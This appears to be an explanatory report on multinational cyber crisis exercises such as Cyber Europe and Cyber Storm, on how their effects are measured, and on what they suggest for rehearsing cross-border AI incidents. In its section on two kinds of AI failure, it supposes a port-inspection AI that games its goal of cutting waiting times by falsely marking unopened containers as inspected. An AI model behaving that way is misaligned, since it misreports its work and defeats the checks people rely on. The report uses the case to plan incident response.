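# What regional cyber crisis exercises teach about rehearsing cross-border AI incident response

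## How crisis exercises work and how their effects can be measured

A crisis exercise is a simulated emergency in which the people who would handle a real one practise their response. Governments, hospitals and companies run exercises for cyberattacks, epidemics and terrorist attacks, usually inside one organisation or one country. A few are much larger. Pisonero Hernández reported in *EU tests cybersecurity reserve in joint exercise* that more than 5,000 people took part in the 2026 edition of Cyber Europe, the EU's cyber exercise, which simulated attacks on rail networks and ports. Exercises on that scale are the obvious model for rehearsing a newer kind of emergency, in which an AI system causes harm in several countries at once. Their usefulness as a model depends on what an exercise can reveal about a real response.

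### From the first plan to the after-action report

Planning takes far longer than play. Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues (2026), in *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology*, the handbook of the EU's cybersecurity agency, divide the work into six phases, and three of them (initiation, design and preparation) come before anyone plays. They advise planners to start at least six months ahead, and they offer a rule of thumb for how much longer a big exercise needs:

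months of preparation = 6 + (days of play × complexity × stakeholder groups) / experience

Complexity, stakeholder groups and the planning team's experience are each scored from 1 to 5. A two-day national exercise that scores 5 for complexity and stakeholders, with a planning team that scores 3 for experience, needs a lead time of 6 + (2 × 5 × 5) / 3, or about 23 months. This is a rough guide at best, because the scores are judgement calls. A lead time of nearly two years is awkward for any exercise about AI, because the systems in the scenario may be out of use before the exercise takes place.

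Planners first decide what they want to test and then write a scenario around it. Zacharis and colleagues build scenarios in three layers. An event is a broad theme, such as a campaign of attacks. Each event contains incidents, which have a start and an end. The lowest layer consists of injects, the pieces of simulated news or evidence that make participants act.

Suppose three neighbouring countries rehearse an attack on their ports. The event is a criminal group's campaign against shipping. One incident is the failure of a single port's booking system from 9 a.m. to 2 p.m. The first inject is an email sent at 9:10 a.m. by the port's operator to the duty officer at the national CSIRT. A CSIRT, or computer security incident response team, handles cyber incidents for a country or an organisation. Its staff work out what happened, contain the damage, collect evidence and help restore the systems.

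A master scenario event list holds all the injects in order. In the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the US federal doctrine for exercises, each entry includes the time, sender, recipient, message, objective and the response that the planners expect. In the port exercise, they might expect the duty officer to warn the other two countries' CSIRTs within an hour. If no warning goes out in that time, the controllers can send a contingency inject, a back-up message that gives the players a second chance, such as a call from a foreign port whose ships are waiting. Staff in a "simulation cell" play that port and anyone else not taking part in the exercise.

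The second chance lets players practise the step they missed, but it weakens the evidence, because they sent the warning only after a hint that they might not get in a real attack. It therefore matters that organisers log every inject and response with its exact time, including the injects they improvise, as Zacharis and colleagues advise. They also want observers to stay silent while players make mistakes, so that the record reflects how the players perform without coaching.

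Two debriefs usually follow an exercise, a "hotwash" immediately after play, while memories are fresh, and a "coldwash" days or weeks later, once participants have had time to think. The organisers then write an after-action report on what the exercise showed and what should change. Reports come in versions for different readers, from "red", for participants only, to "clear", for everyone. Zacharis and colleagues recommend including detailed performance ratings in the restricted versions and only summarised findings in the wider ones. Where organisers follow that advice, outsiders can learn which weaknesses the exercise exposed but seldom how well each team performed.

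A weakness recorded in an exercise report is a lesson identified, and it becomes a lesson implemented once someone corrects it. The EU handbook calls this second stage "lessons learned" and reserves the term for an actual change in behaviour.

Organisations can complete a well-documented corrective action without fixing the problem it was meant to address. Under HSEEP, each corrective action should be specific and have a deadline, and organisations should track it until completion. In the doctrine's model example, several organisations in an imaginary city respond to spills of hazardous material and are confused about who does what. The remedy is a seminar, with a 90-day deadline for its final planning and a 105-day deadline for the list of people to invite. The city could meet both deadlines while the confusion continued. A better check is to run the exercise again after the fix, as Zacharis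 and colleagues recommend. Many organisations seem not to get that far. In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, a study of health staff who responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) note that exercises and real incidents keep producing the same lessons.

### What each type of exercise can test

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through what they would do, without operating real systems. A facilitator presents the scenario and guides the discussion. There is little pressure, and the scenario can skip ahead in time, so one day can cover several stages of a crisis. Skryabina and colleagues say tabletops are especially useful for introducing a new plan, because they bring together agencies that are each responsible for part of it. Tabletops are also cheap. In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation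 Exercises*, Borchers (2026) contrasts them with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where technicians practise hands-on. Borchers finds that tabletops need far fewer resources and are relevant to less technical staff, such as IT managers.

In an operations-based exercise, participants carry out their tasks in real time, with real procedures and tools. The smallest kind is the drill, and the largest is the full-scale exercise. The command-post exercise, which HSEEP and the World Health Organization (WHO) call a "functional exercise", falls between them.

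| Type | What participants do | What it can test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Discuss their response to a scenario | Whether people know the plan and agree on who decides | Whether the tools work and people cope under pressure |
| Drill | Carry out one procedure | A single function, against a set standard | How that function fits with everyone else's |
| Command-post | Run their coordination centres in real time, usually with imaginary crews and equipment | Command and the flow of information between centres | The work on the ground |
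| Full-scale | Respond across many agencies, moving real people and equipment | Most of the response system at once | Surprise, since the players know that it is an exercise |

Exercise labels are not used consistently. HSEEP classifies the "game", in which teams play through a situation under set rules, as discussion-based, whereas the EU handbook classifies it as operations-based. The term "tabletop" also covers a wide range of exercises. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies of tabletops for ambulance crews and others who treat casualties before they reach hospital. In two of the studies, participants rehearsed the rules for sorting casualties. Seven dealt with team decisions under realistic conditions, and only four with coordination between agencies. Results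 from an exercise on sorting casualties provide very little evidence of whether three countries would manage to work together.

Operational exercises take more resources than discussion-based ones, which pushes organisers towards discussion. Zacharis and colleagues estimate four to eight weeks of planning for a tabletop and more than 32 for a large operational exercise. These are presumably weeks of work rather than calendar time, given their six-month minimum. Skryabina and colleagues report that English hospitals had to hold a tabletop every year but a major live exercise and a command-post exercise only every three years. Yet they cite evidence that practice under pressure exposes errors that discussion misses. For example, people at a table will readily agree that the duty officer phones the neighbouring country, but a drill may reveal that the number is out of date.

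The two families of exercise also tend to draw different people. In the EU handbook, discussion exercises are for political decision makers and managers, while operational exercises are mostly for response teams and analysts. This makes sense for training each group, but an exercise with only one of them cannot test the handover from the technicians who notice an attack to the officials who must decide whether to tell another government.

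### Four levels of effect

An exercise takes money and the time of people who have other duties. It is worth running if it changes what organisations do in a real emergency. An organisation's response capacity, meaning what it can actually do, may differ a good deal from how prepared its staff feel.

Evaluators often use a model that Donald Kirkpatrick devised for workplace training, which separates four levels of effect. For the port exercise, the question at each level might be:

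1. Reaction: did the duty officers find the exercise realistic and worth their day?
2. Learning: do they now know whom to warn abroad, and how quickly?
3. Behaviour: when a real attack came eight months later, did they give the warning in time?
4. Results: did the foreign ports suffer less because of it?

Most evaluations stop at the first two levels, reaction and learning. Of the 13 studies in the review by Prashanth and colleagues, ten measured reaction, ten learning, two behaviour and three results (a study could count at several levels). Prashanth and colleagues cite an earlier review by Frégeau and colleagues of 70 studies of medical tabletops, which found the same pattern. Evaluations of technology-based training are not much better. In *Technology-enhanced training for prehospital mass-casualty incident preparedness*, Saouli, AlRahma and colleagues (2026) examined training with virtual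 reality, screen simulations and similar tools. Among 25 completed studies, they found one that measured behaviour at work and none that measured effects on an organisation, even though their definition allowed some behaviour inside a simulator to count as behaviour on the job.

Eight of the 13 tabletop studies and 14 of the 25 technology studies measured what both reviews call "applied learning", which falls between learning and behaviour. This is participants' performance during the exercise itself, judged against an outside standard. Timing how long the duty officer takes to issue a warning after the port operator's email gives better evidence than a feedback form asking how confident the officer felt, but it still only measures performance in a simulation.

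The two recent reviews share several authors, so their counts are not independent, and both concern medical response, not cyber exercises. The evidence from public health looks no better. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect of exercises on real emergencies as an underdeveloped area of research. Ten of its 15 studies evaluated a single exercise, and in many of the 15 the people who designed the exercise also drew the lessons from it. Only six gave enough information to satisfy more than half of the reviewers' quality checklist.

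Few evaluators reach the upper levels, mostly because real emergencies are rare and arrive without notice, as Skryabina and colleagues point out, so nobody can schedule a study around one. Saouli and colleagues add that ethics and safety make it hard to assess responders during a disaster. Even when an emergency does occur, evaluators can't observe how the same people would have responded without the exercise. Organisations that exercise often may also have more staff and money, which would improve their response anyway.

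The handbooks do not solve this. For the "results" level, Zacharis and colleagues propose analytics on participation and performance, feedback platforms, and software that tracks progress through a curriculum. These tools monitor people in exercises and courses, so they would not show whether an exercise had helped a port reopen a day sooner.

The lower levels are still useful, although exercises are better at finding weaknesses than at proving that an organisation can respond well. A poor result at the second level is good evidence of a weakness, because a duty officer who does not know whom to warn will not give the warning. A good result is much weaker evidence of strength, because an officer who knows the number may still hesitate to call it with a real minister on the other line.

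### Two kinds of AI failure

A cross-border AI incident is an event that is caused by an AI system and whose harm or containment involves more than one country. The system may be compromised, meaning that an attacker has stolen it, altered it or taken it over. Or it may be misbehaving, meaning that it acts against the intentions of its developer and users without an attacker directing it.

In a hypothetical example, ports in three countries use the same AI system to schedule and record container inspections. In the compromised case, a smuggler steals an engineer's password and alters the system so that it marks the smuggler's containers as inspected. In the misbehaving case, nobody has broken in. The developer trained the system to cut waiting times, and it has begun to mark unopened containers as inspected because inspections cause delay.

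On the first morning, the two cases look the same from the quayside, with unopened containers in three countries and paperwork that shows them as checked. A CSIRT can handle the compromised system much as it would any break-in, by shutting the intruder out and restoring a clean copy. The misbehaving system has no intruder, and a clean copy would do the same thing again. Cyber exercises mostly prepare people for break-ins. Zacharis and colleagues treat the threat actor, the simulated adversary, as one of the main elements of a scenario, but there is no adversary when a system misbehaves without being compromised.

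Hospitals and cyber teams can check their exercises against some real emergencies. There is almost no such record for cross-border AI incidents, so nobody can yet directly measure how exercises affect behaviour and results in them. Any estimate of what an AI exercise would achieve has to rely on evidence from cyber and health emergencies, which is a safer guide to incidents where an AI system is compromised than to those where it misbehaves.

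## What the after-action reports of EU-wide cyber exercises record

The nearest existing rehearsal for a cross-border AI incident is an exercise in which many governments respond to the same cyberattack. The EU has run one, Cyber Europe, since 2010. It makes a good test case because ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes an after-action report. The 2024 report is mostly about how the players felt, but the two or three pages on what they did are more useful and less flattering.

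### Three layers and the exercises that connect them

A cyberattack on several EU countries involves three layers of officials. The technical layer is the CSIRTs Network, which links the national computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) so that analysts in Lisbon and Tallinn can tell they are looking at the same malware. The operational layer is EU-CyCLONe, the European Cyber Crisis Liaison Organisation Network, which brings together the national authorities in charge of cyber crisis management to build a shared picture of the crisis. According to ENISA's *BlueOLEx 2024 exercise* (2024), the country that holds the presidency of the Council of the EU chairs the network, and ENISA acts as its secretariat. The political layer consists of ministers and heads of government, who decide matters such as whether to publicly blame a foreign state.

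Much of the difficulty is in moving an incident from one layer to the next. Suppose ransomware locks the booking system of a port, and the national CSIRT deals with it without needing to tell anyone else. Two days later the same ransomware appears in ports in two other countries. The CSIRTs Network can establish that this is one attack, but someone then has to decide whether it is serious enough for EU-CyCLONe, and later whether ministers must act. An escalation threshold is the condition for moving an incident up a layer or across to other countries. If it is too low, senior officials spend their time on routine incidents, and if it is too high, they learn about the crisis from the news.

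The EU Cyber Blueprint is the plan for who does what at each layer in a large cyber crisis. The Council adopted the current version in June 2025 as a recommendation, so it does not legally bind the member states.

ENISA supports three exercises that cover different parts of this structure:

| Exercise | Main players | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| CySOPex | Officers of the EU-CyCLONe authorities | Yearly since 2021 |
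| BlueOLEx | Heads of the EU-CyCLONe authorities | Yearly since 2019 |
| Cyber Europe | Both networks, companies, regulators and EU bodies | Every two years since 2010 |

Cyber Europe is the only exercise in which the CSIRTs Network and EU-CyCLONe play alongside the companies under attack, so it is the best place to look for problems between them. It normally runs every two years, but Covid-19 delayed the 2020 exercise to 2022. The eighth edition took place in 2026.

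ENISA develops each Cyber Europe scenario with planners from the member states. Participating organisations also have local planners, who set their team's objectives and help players who get stuck. In 2024 the organisers and most national planners sat in a control centre in Athens, while the players took part online. The players analyse technical evidence, make decisions and deal with simulated journalists and government spokespeople as events unfold, which makes Cyber Europe an operations-based exercise. It is closest to the command-post type, since the power stations and pipelines in the scenario are imaginary.

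### How players rated Cyber Europe 2024

The scenario for ENISA's exercise on 19 and 20 June 2024 started from a dispute between the EU and a fictitious foreign state. In the scenario, according to ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2024* (2024), propaganda was swaying public opinion and sophisticated hacking groups were exploiting weaknesses in Europe's energy infrastructure. The players came from electricity grid operators, gas storage operators, data centres, national energy regulators, the two networks and several EU bodies. The organisers used around 28,000 injects over the two days.

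The number of players is unclear. ENISA estimates around 5,000 participants in its after-action report, but an earlier ENISA news item mentioned over 1,000 experts, and about 1,000 people downloaded a certificate of participation. These figures could all be right, since many players would not bother with a certificate and "experts" may have meant a narrower group. But ENISA does not explain how it arrived at its estimate. The survey results come from at least 64% of the players, which would be about 3,200 people out of 5,000 or 640 out of 1,000. Either number is large enough for a survey, so the sample size matters less than the limits on what a survey of players can measure.

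ENISA collected evidence in three rounds. Before the exercise, surveys asked participants about their expectations and also asked players about their confidence. During the exercise, observers watched and held one-to-one interviews, and the planners took part in a hotwash (an immediate debrief) at the end. The organisers also tracked social media posts, where 62% of the comments were positive. The day after, participants filled in a second set of surveys. The answers therefore reflect opinions within about a day of the exercise, and the data don't show what players remembered or had changed six months later.

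Among the 64% of players who answered the surveys, 92% felt that the two-day exercise had significantly improved their readiness. Even if every player who did not answer disagreed, a majority of all players (92% of 64%, or about 59%) felt that it had.

It is much harder to conclude that players became better at handling an attack. ENISA reports that more than half of the experts initially had reservations about their preparedness, and that 82% of players said afterwards that they could effectively carry out business continuity processes, the procedures that keep essential services running. The two figures come from different questions, so the difference between them does not measure improvement. No one checked the players' claim by asking them to restore a service within a set time. In terms of the four levels of effect, these figures record reactions and players' own estimates of their learning.

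About 60% of players who had taken part in an earlier edition of Cyber Europe felt prepared or extremely prepared for the exercise, compared with 30% of first-time players. Repeated practice could explain the difference. But organisations that come back every two years could also have had larger security teams to begin with, or returning players could just know how the exercise works.

ENISA gives reasons for caution about these figures. It found a gap between how prepared players thought they were and how prepared they turned out to be, especially among newcomers. Planners also tended to be more confident in their teams than the players' feedback justified. This difference was small, but it matters because planners decide how hard to make the exercise for their organisation, and a planner who overrates the team has little reason to test the basics.

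### What the observers saw

Observers recorded a more mixed performance than the surveys suggest. Energy operators reported incidents to their national authorities and CSIRTs, and the two sides cooperated smoothly. But ENISA found no evidence that operators exchanged information with each other at regional or EU level. In a real campaign against the grid, the first company hit would know details that the next could use immediately, such as which file the attackers had sent and which control system they had targeted. If it told only its own government, the warning would have to pass through its own country's authorities and then another's before reaching a company that might be next.

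A simulated incident at a gas storage site, involving two member states, exposed a weakness in that official route too. An operator normally reports to its own country's authorities, who then have to work out whether the incident affects anyone abroad and, if so, tell the other country. The observers found that this happened only when the CSIRT or cybersecurity authority that received the report thought about cross-border effects. They saw no clear evidence that staff asked about such effects when reports came in. Some CSIRTs named other affected states, but there was no record of how they had identified them.

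Every organisation could therefore meet its formal duties while a neighbouring country remained unaware of the incident. Suppose a gas storage operator in country A reports a fault at 10 a.m., and the CSIRT logs it, opens a case and sends help, all within the deadline. Country B draws gas from the same site, but the report doesn't mention B, and the duty officer doesn't ask. B finds out when the pressure drops, yet auditors checking A's paperwork would find nothing wrong.

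The same could easily happen with an AI system that several countries use. A hospital might report that its software has started giving odd recommendations, and the local authority might treat this as a local fault. Other countries may then be warned only if a duty officer asks who else uses the system.

ENISA also found that cybersecurity authorities could analyse the malware but struggled to assess how an attack would affect energy supply, such as the consequences of losing a particular substation or storage site. Coordination between these authorities and energy operators within countries was too weak for an incident that spread over several states.

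An EU network code on cybersecurity could help in an electricity incident, because it sets out how to assess cross-border impact and involves the authorities that make up EU-CyCLONe. Gas had no equivalent, so when the simulated gas incident crossed a border, there was no procedure for activating measures in response.

These weaknesses need different remedies. Governments have to supply the missing gas procedure, and practice won't make up for its absence. The unasked question about effects abroad might need only an extra line on the reporting form and a drill to check that duty officers use it. Getting operators to talk to competitors in other countries is probably harder, because it depends on trust and on lawyers being comfortable with it. Exercises are well suited to exposing all of these weaknesses, but more exercises would improve only some of them.

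The observations deserve more trust than the ratings because they concern what people did during the exercise. ENISA also had good reason to present its own exercise as a success, which makes its unfavourable findings more credible. Still, the observations are impressions, as ENISA acknowledges, and it does not say how many observers there were or what they were told to look for. "No evidence" of an exchange may mean that nobody was watching when one operator called another.

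The player surveys and the observers' findings conflict on cooperation. Players rated themselves strongly on coordinating responses, and their view of their own cooperation and information sharing improved noticeably after the exercise. But observers found no sharing between operators in different countries. The players may have been thinking of colleagues in their own organisation and their own CSIRT, with whom cooperation did go well. People who have never needed to call a counterpart abroad may not notice a lack of cross-border contact.

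One of ENISA's stated aims for its 2024 exercise was to check the speed and effectiveness of the channels between the technical CSIRTs Network and the operational EU-CyCLONe, and whether escalation between them worked. ENISA concludes that the exercise met its key objectives overall. But in the public report it does not state how long escalation took, when in the scenario the CSIRTs Network brought in EU-CyCLONe, or whether that was early enough. The restricted versions may well contain this information, but planners of cross-border exercises cannot tell from the public one how well the handover went.

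### Eight lessons about the exercise itself

ENISA lists eight lessons identified in 2024, each with someone responsible for it and a target date. Five came out of the data it collected:

- involve local planners in the evaluation
- give players feedback
- bring in people from more departments
- make it better known that planners can adapt the scenario to their country
- build a dashboard that tracks injects

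The other three came out of the planning. The organisers should prepare the technical tools earlier, agree on decisions with planners sooner, and keep the documentation in one place. All eight are about running a better exercise, and none covers the gas procedure, the missing question about effects abroad or the lack of communication between operators, so these findings have no owner or deadline.

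The main reason is ENISA's mandate. The agency can change its own exercise, but for weaknesses in a company, a sector or a member state it can usually only offer guidance. The state or organisation that found the problem has to fix it. Each also gathered its own findings during the exercise, which ENISA does not see. Some gas operators and national authorities may therefore have corrected the weaknesses found in 2024 without any public record, and others may have done nothing, but readers of the report cannot tell which.

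Still, some lessons about running the exercise affect how far anyone can trust its results. Players received thousands of injects, but planners had no central view of which ones had arrived and what the players had done with them. ENISA wants a dashboard to provide that view, partly because it would give evaluators an objective check "beyond self-assessment from Players", although it warns that money and staff are limited. Without such a record, evaluators have to rely on what observers happened to see and what players say about themselves.

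Some players also could not use the technical tools properly and received critical information late, which held back their performance. So if a team failed to analyse a piece of malware in time, it may have lacked the skill, or it may have had trouble opening the file. ENISA recommends practice sessions beforehand, which should help distinguish the two.

Players also asked for feedback during the exercise on how they were performing. ENISA deliberately withheld it so that they would feel the stress of handling several tasks at once, and now recommends detailed walkthroughs afterward. That seems the right trade-off for an exercise meant to test people, but a player who got something wrong on the first morning may have gone home without knowing it and still reported a gain in readiness.

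ENISA's reporting on its wider work has the same weakness. Its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) states that the agency improved the skills of over 75,000 professionals through exercises, challenges and awareness-raising. That figure indicates roughly how many people ENISA reached, but not how many of them now handle incidents better.

Perhaps the most promising idea in the 2024 report, though it gets only a few lines, is ENISA's offer to let countries or sectors replay parts of the scenario to check whether changes they have made work. Replaying the gas incident would cost little compared with a whole Cyber Europe, and the result would be easy to judge by whether the neighbouring country received a warning. ENISA says that how widely it can offer replays will depend on demand and priorities.

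### From the 2024 findings to the 2026 exercise

In the second half of 2024, heads of the national cyber crisis authorities met in Rome for BlueOLEx, a follow-up exercise that built on the Cyber Europe scenario. Technical experts attended as observers. According to ENISA, the discussions covered information sharing and the criteria for escalation, and the lessons were to feed into the ongoing revision of the Blueprint.

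This is the clearest path from an exercise to a change of procedure in the EU's public record. The same scenario went from technicians to executives within months, the executives discussed a problem that matters for any cross-border crisis, and in June 2025 the EU adopted a new version of its crisis plan, the Blueprint. BlueOLEx could plausibly have shaped the new Blueprint, but it did not prompt the revision, which had already started. ENISA does not tie any provision of the plan to a particular finding. EU governments had another reason to rewrite it, because the EU's newer cybersecurity directive, NIS2, had given EU-CyCLONe a formal role after the old plan was written.

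BlueOLEx also did not test the weakest point of 2024. Executives who discuss when to escalate assume that the incident has already reached them, with an indication of which countries it affects. In the simulated gas incident, the trouble began earlier, with whoever read the operator's report. A tabletop exercise for agency heads cannot test that step, even with technical experts watching.

Cyber Europe 2026, held on 10 and 11 June, was the first EU-wide test of the new Blueprint. In the scenario outlined in ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026), attackers compromised port logistics and ship navigation, which halted cargo and led to near-collisions. Cross-border trains stopped. Ransomware paralysed transport authorities and ticketing services and exposed passengers' data, which hacktivists then used to spread disinformation. The players had to coordinate at the technical, operational and political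 levels. According to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026), the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine took part as partner countries from outside the EU.

The exercise was also the first Cyber Europe to test the Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of incident response services from trusted private companies that ENISA operates under the EU's Cyber Solidarity Act. Players were expected to request help by following ENISA's written procedure. An exercise is a good way to test this procedure because an evaluator can time it from the first request to the moment a response team starts work. If a form requires information that a port under attack cannot supply, players will probably discover this during the two days of play.

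The exercise's harder test was of the Blueprint, which the Commission says is meant to clarify roles and responsibilities in a crisis. Roles that are clear on paper may break down in the first hours of an attack that hits ships and trains in several countries at once. To judge whether they did, readers would need to know when the CSIRTs Network alerted EU-CyCLONe, what information went with the alert, and whether the players followed the plan or relied on people they already knew. ENISA has promised after-action reports that will identify weaknesses, but none appears to have been published by early December 2026.

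Audit findings provide a partial substitute. In September 2026 the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, criticised the EU's ability to detect and respond to large cyber incidents. *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the auditors considered insufficient information sharing the main weakness. They also found that a lack of formally defined roles was hampering cooperation between the national CSIRTs and EU-CyCLONe, the same handover that Cyber Europe 2024 set out to test.

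The auditors did not organise the exercises, so their finding is independent evidence that the link between the technical and operational layers was a problem. It does not prove that the Blueprint failed, because the auditors may have done most of their work before the new plan had time to take effect, and certainly did so before anyone could act on the June 2026 exercise.

Muncaster reports that the auditors also attribute the limited information sharing to national security laws, which restrict what countries can share, and to member states' slowness in writing NIS2 into their own law. An exercise would struggle to reveal these causes. In 2024, observers saw that some teams were ready to share information and others were not, and ENISA advised promoting "a culture of sharing". That advice is sensible if the reluctant teams were merely unused to sharing, but it will achieve nothing if their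 lawyers had told them not to. Observers would do better to ask players why they withheld information and record the answers.

Some of the shared infrastructure was missing as well. The EU has been building the European Cybersecurity Alert System, with cross-border hubs meant to spot attacks early. Two of the hubs had not begun operating because of procurement delays, and the system still lacked the necessary cooperation agreements, technical standards and common classification system. According to Euronews' *The EU spent billions on a cyberattack shield* (2026), the system was still not fully switched on roughly 20 months after the EU built it. Escalation thresholds depend on the missing classification system. If one country rates an attack as "severe" and its neighbour rates it as "moderate", only the first will escalate it.

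In November, the news site Eunews reported on a new ENISA study that found European cybersecurity was improving but gaps remained in coordination and crisis management (Magenta, 2026).

The design of Cyber Europe makes it difficult to count which weaknesses recur across editions. The sector changes each time, from energy in 2024 to rail and shipping in 2026, so most of the companies that made a mistake in one exercise do not take part in the next. ENISA also changed its after-action report in 2024 to put more emphasis on participants' insights, and a finding may appear in one report but not another because the evaluators looked for different things. The two networks are the main constant. If the 2026 report covers the handover between them in enough detail, it will be the first good opportunity to compare the same participants before and after a change in the rules.

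The evidence on what happened to the gas operators after 2024 is indirect. ENISA also rates how mature cybersecurity is in each critical sector, and Security Affairs' *ENISA NIS360 2026* reports that gas strengthened its position within the moderate band in the latest ratings. The exercise may not be the reason, because road transport, shipping and health also improved and none of them was a target sector in 2024. The article attributes the gains to greater political attention, cybersecurity legislation that helps organisations justify investment, and gradual improvements in information sharing and incident preparedness. Exercises may have contributed to the last of these, but the ratings do not isolate their effect.

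A sector's general maturity also does not show whether one country warns another. Rerunning the gas incident with the same authorities would be the surest way to find out. Cyber Europe 2026 turned to ports and railways, so unless a country or the gas sector accepts ENISA's offer of a replay, the question may stay open until the exercise returns to energy.

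## Cyber exercises in Asia, North America and NATO, and what their designs can test

Cyber Europe puts technicians, crisis authorities and companies into one exercise, but outsiders cannot tell how well the handover between them works. Organisers elsewhere have mostly designed exercises that isolate one part of the problem. For example, if a smuggler alters the inspection software that three countries' ports share, somebody has to warn the two countries that haven't noticed yet. Technicians have to shut the attacker out while ships keep arriving, and somebody needs the authority to tell the ports to stop using the software. An organiser can time the warning and score the technicians. Disputes over authority are harder to measure, and the cheapest way to reveal them is to sit the officials down together.

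| Design | Examples | What it can measure or reveal | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill between CSIRTs | APCERT and ASEAN drills | Whether a message reaches the right desk | Decisions above the technical teams |
| National exercise with foreign partners | Cyber Storm | How reports move between companies, agencies and allies | Top-level decisions, if time runs out |
| Live-fire exercise | Locked Shields | How well defenders keep systems running | Whether and when to ask for help |
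| Policy tabletop | Counter Ransomware Initiative, Malaysia's interagency tabletop | Disagreements over who decides | Whether contacts and tools work |

### Drills between response teams

The Asia Pacific Computer Emergency Response Team (APCERT), a regional association of CSIRTs, holds an annual drill. In the 2026 scenario, attackers abused the software that IT departments use to manage computers remotely. Taiwan's response team, TWCERT/CC (2026), reports that 23 CSIRTs from 18 economies took part, plus two from partner networks in Africa and the Islamic world. TWCERT/CC's analysts investigated the simulated break-in, traced the attackers' path and practised helping the affected organisations.

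The 2025 drill, "When Ransomware Meets Generative AI", came closer to an AI incident. Its scenario included malicious code that generative AI had produced unintentionally (TWCERT/CC, 2025). That resembles a misbehaving AI system more than a compromised one, because the AI could have produced the code without an attacker asking for it. But TWCERT/CC does not mention any task that involved tracing the AI tool or warning its other users. A team could have removed the code and closed the case while the tool kept producing it elsewhere.

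The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has its own annual drill, which Singapore has hosted since 2006. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CERTS From ASEAN Member States Gather In Singapore For The First Time* (2025) describes the 20th edition, in October 2025, which dealt with attacks on the devices that connect an organisation's network to the internet. It involved 36 responders from the ten member states, Timor-Leste and five partner countries, or roughly two people per country. A group that small can ensure that each country's responders have met someone they can phone in the others, but it cannot test a national response.

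Drills like these are well suited to measurement, because a log of injects and replies would show whether each message reached the right place and how long the reply took. The public accounts from TWCERT/CC and the Singaporean agency give themes and participants but none of these measurements. They report that 23 teams took part, but not whether any team failed to reply.

The ASEAN drills have also served as trial runs for new arrangements. In 2024, Singapore's team took part from the newly launched ASEAN Regional CERT, a shared response centre, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *19th Iteration of ASEAN Cyber Emergency Response Team (CERT) Incident Response Drill* (2024). A year later, participants used the centre's new information-sharing channel in an exercise for the first time, five months after it opened. The channel changes how the countries contact each other, although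 the agency does not credit an earlier drill with prompting it. TWCERT/CC does not name any change that followed an APCERT drill in either of its accounts.

The channel's first trial was easy because the 2025 drill was the first that participants attended in person, so they could speak directly to anyone who didn't answer a message. Singapore International Cyber Week's *ASEAN CERT Incident Drill (ACID)* (2026) announced a virtual drill for October 2026, which is a better test of whether messages from another country get through.

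### Cyber Storm

The US exercise Cyber Storm is the nearest equivalent of Cyber Europe. It began in 2006 and now takes place every two years, with players responding from their own workplaces. *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), the after-action report from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers the April 2024 edition, in which more than 2,200 people took part over three days. They came from over 100 companies, 35 federal departments and agencies, 13 states (some only as observers) and 11 partner countries. In the scenario, a group called the NS9 Snakes broke into poorly configured cloud accounts, mainly those of food and farming companies.

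CISA gives no performance scores. Like ENISA, it relies on observers' notes, questionnaires and debriefs, but it is more specific about where cooperation between countries broke down. Governments described their situations to each other only in general terms, so they could tell that others were under attack too but could not understand the whole campaign. They considered much of the technical detail, including what companies had reported to them, too sensitive to send abroad, and participants found that they lacked the authority or the means to share it. CISA still describes the existing channels as effective, which can be true if messages reached the right people without the useful detail.

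Foreign partners also had a more basic problem, because several CISA offices work with other countries and it was unclear which should be the main contact in a given incident. CISA recommends choosing one lead office, which would be easy, but sets no deadline.

The 2024 exercise also exposed a disagreement over an escalation threshold. CISA and other agencies used the national scoring system to rate the simulated attack "High (Orange)". The Cyber Response Group, which the National Security Council convenes, thought "Severe (Red)" was more realistic because of the attack's size. Some key agencies gave no rating because they were short of resources. Since parts of one government rated the same attack differently, a dozen governments would probably do so too. The group recommended setting up the body that coordinates the federal response to a major incident, but there wasn't enough time for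 players to see it operate fully.

The best record of follow-up to a Cyber Storm exercise covers the first one, held in February 2006. The Department of Homeland Security, which ran it, drew eight lessons and listed 66 corrective activities. The US Government Accountability Office checked the evidence for each activity in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008). By mid-2008 the department had completed 42 and reported completing one more but could not prove it. Another 16 were under way with no completion date, and seven were still only planned. The department had already run Cyber Storm II that March, and many of the same problems came up again.

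Many participants told the auditors that the second exercise had led their organisations to update their contact lists. This gain is modest and lasts only until people change jobs, but an organiser can easily check it by calling the numbers. According to GAO, the department had completed all 66 corrective activities by September 2010, before Cyber Storm III. No exercise in the EU programme has a public record of outsiders checking each corrective action and following them all to completion.

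Even so, completing the list did not solve the problem of sharing information with other countries. Participants in 2006 wanted an established way to share information with allied countries, and in 2008 the department was still working on secure communications with all its international partners. In 2024, players could reach their foreign counterparts but often could not send them technical data. Secure communications are not enough for this, because people also need permission to share sensitive information. Some of the 2024 difficulty may be new, since CISA dates only from 2018 and most of the players had changed.

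Cyber Storm III was also the main test of a new National Cyber Incident Response Plan. The organisers intended to use the findings to refine the plan, according to CISA's history of the series, *Cyber Storm*. The government published the plan in 2016, six years after the exercise. CISA does not identify any provision that came out of the exercise, so the link is plausible but unproven, as is the link between BlueOLEx and the EU Blueprint.

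CISA planned the tenth edition of Cyber Storm for autumn 2026, with 2,000 participants. Its announcement, in HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*, uses testimonials to support the series. One state agency's representative estimated that Cyber Storm had improved the agency's position tenfold, but the announcement includes no measurement to support that figure. The GAO audit is much better evidence of the exercise's value.

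### Locked Shields

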